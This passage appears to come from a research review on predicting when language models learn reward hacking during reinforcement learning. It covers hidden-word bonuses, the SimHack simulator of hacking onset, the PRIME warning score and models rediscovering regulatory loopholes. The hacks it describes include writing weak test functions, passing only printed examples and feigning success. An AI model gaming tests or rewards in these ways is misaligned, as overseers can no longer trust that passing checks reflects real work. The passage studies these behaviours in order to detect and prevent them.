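where *FPR* is the pattern's false-positive rate and *q*₀ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 99.3% of comparisons, compared with 97.4% for exposure. It also helps explain the one wrong prediction. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for all answers, so the pattern had little to gain. The hard and easy sets came from different mixtures of sources, however, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap between them.

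Prime Intellect found that tasks could be too easy as well as too hard. It asked for short texts about exercise that satisfied up to nine conditions, such as using no commas, while secretly rewarding use of the word "silver".

| What the visible reward required | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All nine conditions at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
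| The easiest condition only | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one of the nine | 1 from the start | 51 |
| As many of the nine as possible | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| As many of seven as possible | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

If every text earns the same visible reward, only the hidden reward distinguishes them. Under group relative policy optimisation, if only one text in a group of eight contained "silver" and the texts were otherwise equal, that text would get a weight of about +2.47, however small the hidden bonus was. If the texts also differ in how well they meet the conditions, those differences compete with the bonus. Prime Intellect reports only one onset per setting, so small differences between the onsets in the table may be due to chance.

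The two experiments' results differ on easy tasks because their flaws work differently. Lyu and colleagues' patterns replace a solution, so a model that can already solve the problem gains little from them. Adding the word "silver" to a finished text earns a bonus, which matters most when the model can already do everything else. Making tasks easier may therefore discourage shortcuts but encourage padding.

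A rule against the flaw can also backfire. Prime Intellect added a condition that no word could contain the letter "v", which ruled out "silver". The model adopted "silver" more readily, probably because the new condition made it harder to improve the visible reward. Telling the model not to write about metals also made the behaviour start earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five already trained models puzzles with built-in ways to cheat, such as access to the hidden solution. Most cheated more as the puzzles became harder. The experiment didn't train them further, so it can't show when a learner would start cheating.

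### Simulating a training run

Trainers also choose the order of the problems, the learning rate and how many answers to sample. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) call such choices the training recipe and forecast their combined effect. They fit a simulator to a few runs of a small model, then use it to predict how a larger model will behave under untried recipes.

Qwen3 models were trained on LeetCode programming problems with two kinds of loophole. In one, a model could write its own test function and pass by making the test too weak. In the other, it could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the problem. In both cases, a real solution also earned full reward.

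The simulator keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model's next answer is correct, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws answers to the problems in the recipe and compares their rewards with the average for the same problem. It then updates all the problems, because learning to hack one can make hacking another more likely. Let Δ be the amount that training has so far added to the log-odds of a hack relative to "something else". Without a term that smooths changes over time, the update is

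Δ′ = (1 + η*A*)Δ + η*b*,

where η is the learning rate. The number *b* adds a new push towards or away from hacking, and *A* strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both depend on the answers just drawn and on influences between problems that the simulator has learned from the earlier runs. A similar equation updates the log-odds of a correct answer.

Suppose Δ = 2, η = 1, *A* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.1. Then Δ′ = 1.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 2.2, so the odds of a hack relative to "something else" rise by about 22%. The onset is the first step at which at least half the answers are hacks, and repeating the simulation with different random draws gives a range of possible onsets.

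Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset of hacking under eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached half and the onset defaulted to the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

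The forecasts also helped in choosing the order of problems. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the model reaches the hard problems after it has already found hacks, and correct answers to those problems are too rare to compete with the hacks. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average under four orders selected with the simulator than under four ordinary orders. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make hacking begin earlier, because the model found rare hacks sooner.

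The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The simulator also needs each problem's starting probabilities. Deng and colleagues estimated these from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million answers in total, roughly twenty times as many as an average run of the larger model used.

The simulator can forecast only hacks that a program can detect, because it needs a label for every answer. In the experiment with printed examples, an answer counted as a hack only if it passed all the examples and none of the other tests. A partly correct answer that passed the examples but failed on unusual inputs counted as "something else". Such answers are the most typical result of partial feedback, but the simulator doesn't forecast their spread separately.

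### When the starting rate misleads

Studies by Prime Intellect and by Lyu and colleagues found that more frequent flaws tend to spread sooner. Deng and colleagues report cases where a policy that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach the onset. These findings are compatible because the first two studies mainly compared flaws under the same recipe, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes.

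A simple calculation shows how the order can reverse. Suppose a shortcut always passes, honest attempts succeed at a fixed rate *s*, and the policy follows replicator dynamics. The log of the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts then rises at the rate 1 − *s*. If shortcuts start at a share *p*, they reach half of all answers after

ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / (1 − *s*)

units of time. A policy that starts with 5% shortcuts and succeeds on 80% of honest attempts takes 14.7 units. One that starts with only 1% shortcuts but succeeds on 20% of honest attempts takes 5.7.

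An overall hacking rate can also combine behaviours that are not equally likely to spread during training. In the experiment with printed examples, most programs that passed only the examples were failed attempts at a solution. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer at first but eventually became dominant.

How soon a learner exploits a flaw also depends on whether the flaw tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a judge's score for one irrelevant feature at a time. For each feature, they divided its odds of appearing in successful answers by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. On an instruction-following task, exploitation began at step 116 for certain favoured words, which had a ratio of 1.09, and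 at step 478 for self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53. The pattern agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that phrases found in good answers spread more easily, but it comes from only six cases, because two of the eight combinations of feature and task never led to exploitation.

Trainers can't apply a safe starting rate from one training recipe to another, because it depends on the length and speed of training. Shang and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, wrong rewards for sufficiently rare answers barely change the policy. In their bound, the maximum safe starting rate shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in their main runs below an exposure of 1.92 rewarded uses per step. In Prime Intellect's experiment, "Tuesday" started at an exposure of about 0.2 and still reached nearly half the stories in 100 steps, but the learning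 rate was a hundred times higher.

### Warning signs during training

Measurements during training can detect a change that wasn't evident in the starting policy. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known loopholes. They regularly showed it programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it exploited them. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The paper's PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three grades were at least 4.

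The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before hacks settled above 25% of answers. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate showed. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest.

The researchers then took a model that was already hacking and switched to the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the PRIME score barely changed. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking rose above 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low hacking rate can therefore be misleading if the model has exploited the reward before.

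The PRIME score can give trainers time to stop a run, but it can't help them choose a reward before training. Beigi and colleagues also chose the 0.35 threshold to describe runs they had already seen, and they tested only coding tasks with known loopholes.

In a second project, EleutherAI tried to estimate the rate of exploits that were still too rare to count. Its researchers started a model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit and measured how often the exploit followed. They then adjusted for how likely the model was to write that text unprompted. Early estimates were too low by a factor of about 100 to 100,000. One reason is that most early exploits came from reasoning that didn't mention exploiting anything.

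The trend in the estimates perfectly separated exploits that later became common from those that didn't. However, the test mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on other material, which is much easier than predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning.

### Behaviours nobody has listed

Evolvability, the chance that a change improves the score, can forecast whether the score will keep rising but not whether the behaviour is wanted. Exposure, SimHack and the PRIME score rely on some behaviours being labelled as unwanted, which makes them more useful for partial feedback, but they can forecast only behaviours that someone has already described. For example, Lyu and colleagues had detectors for 14 patterns, Prime Intellect knew the hidden word, and Beigi and colleagues knew all three loopholes.

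Lists of known flaws can be far from complete. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in 32 simulated regulatory settings with loopholes that real regulators had later closed. The models rediscovered about 61% of these loopholes without being told to look for any. Depending on the group of settings, 13% to 34% of the strategies they found matched no known loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised their developers. In one, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to feign success. These cases don't show how common such surprises are, but a list written before training would probably have left out many of these behaviours.

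Trainers can cover some unlisted behaviours by labelling the starting policy's accepted answers as right or wrong, which doesn't require predicting what the errors look like. If a behaviour never appears in 4,000 answers, they can be 95% confident that the policy produces it less than 0.075% of the time. At 256 answers per step, its exposure is then at most 0.19, about where "Tuesday" started. A behaviour that the sample missed could therefore still take over if the training recipe is fast enough, and so could one that becomes likely only after training has changed the policy.
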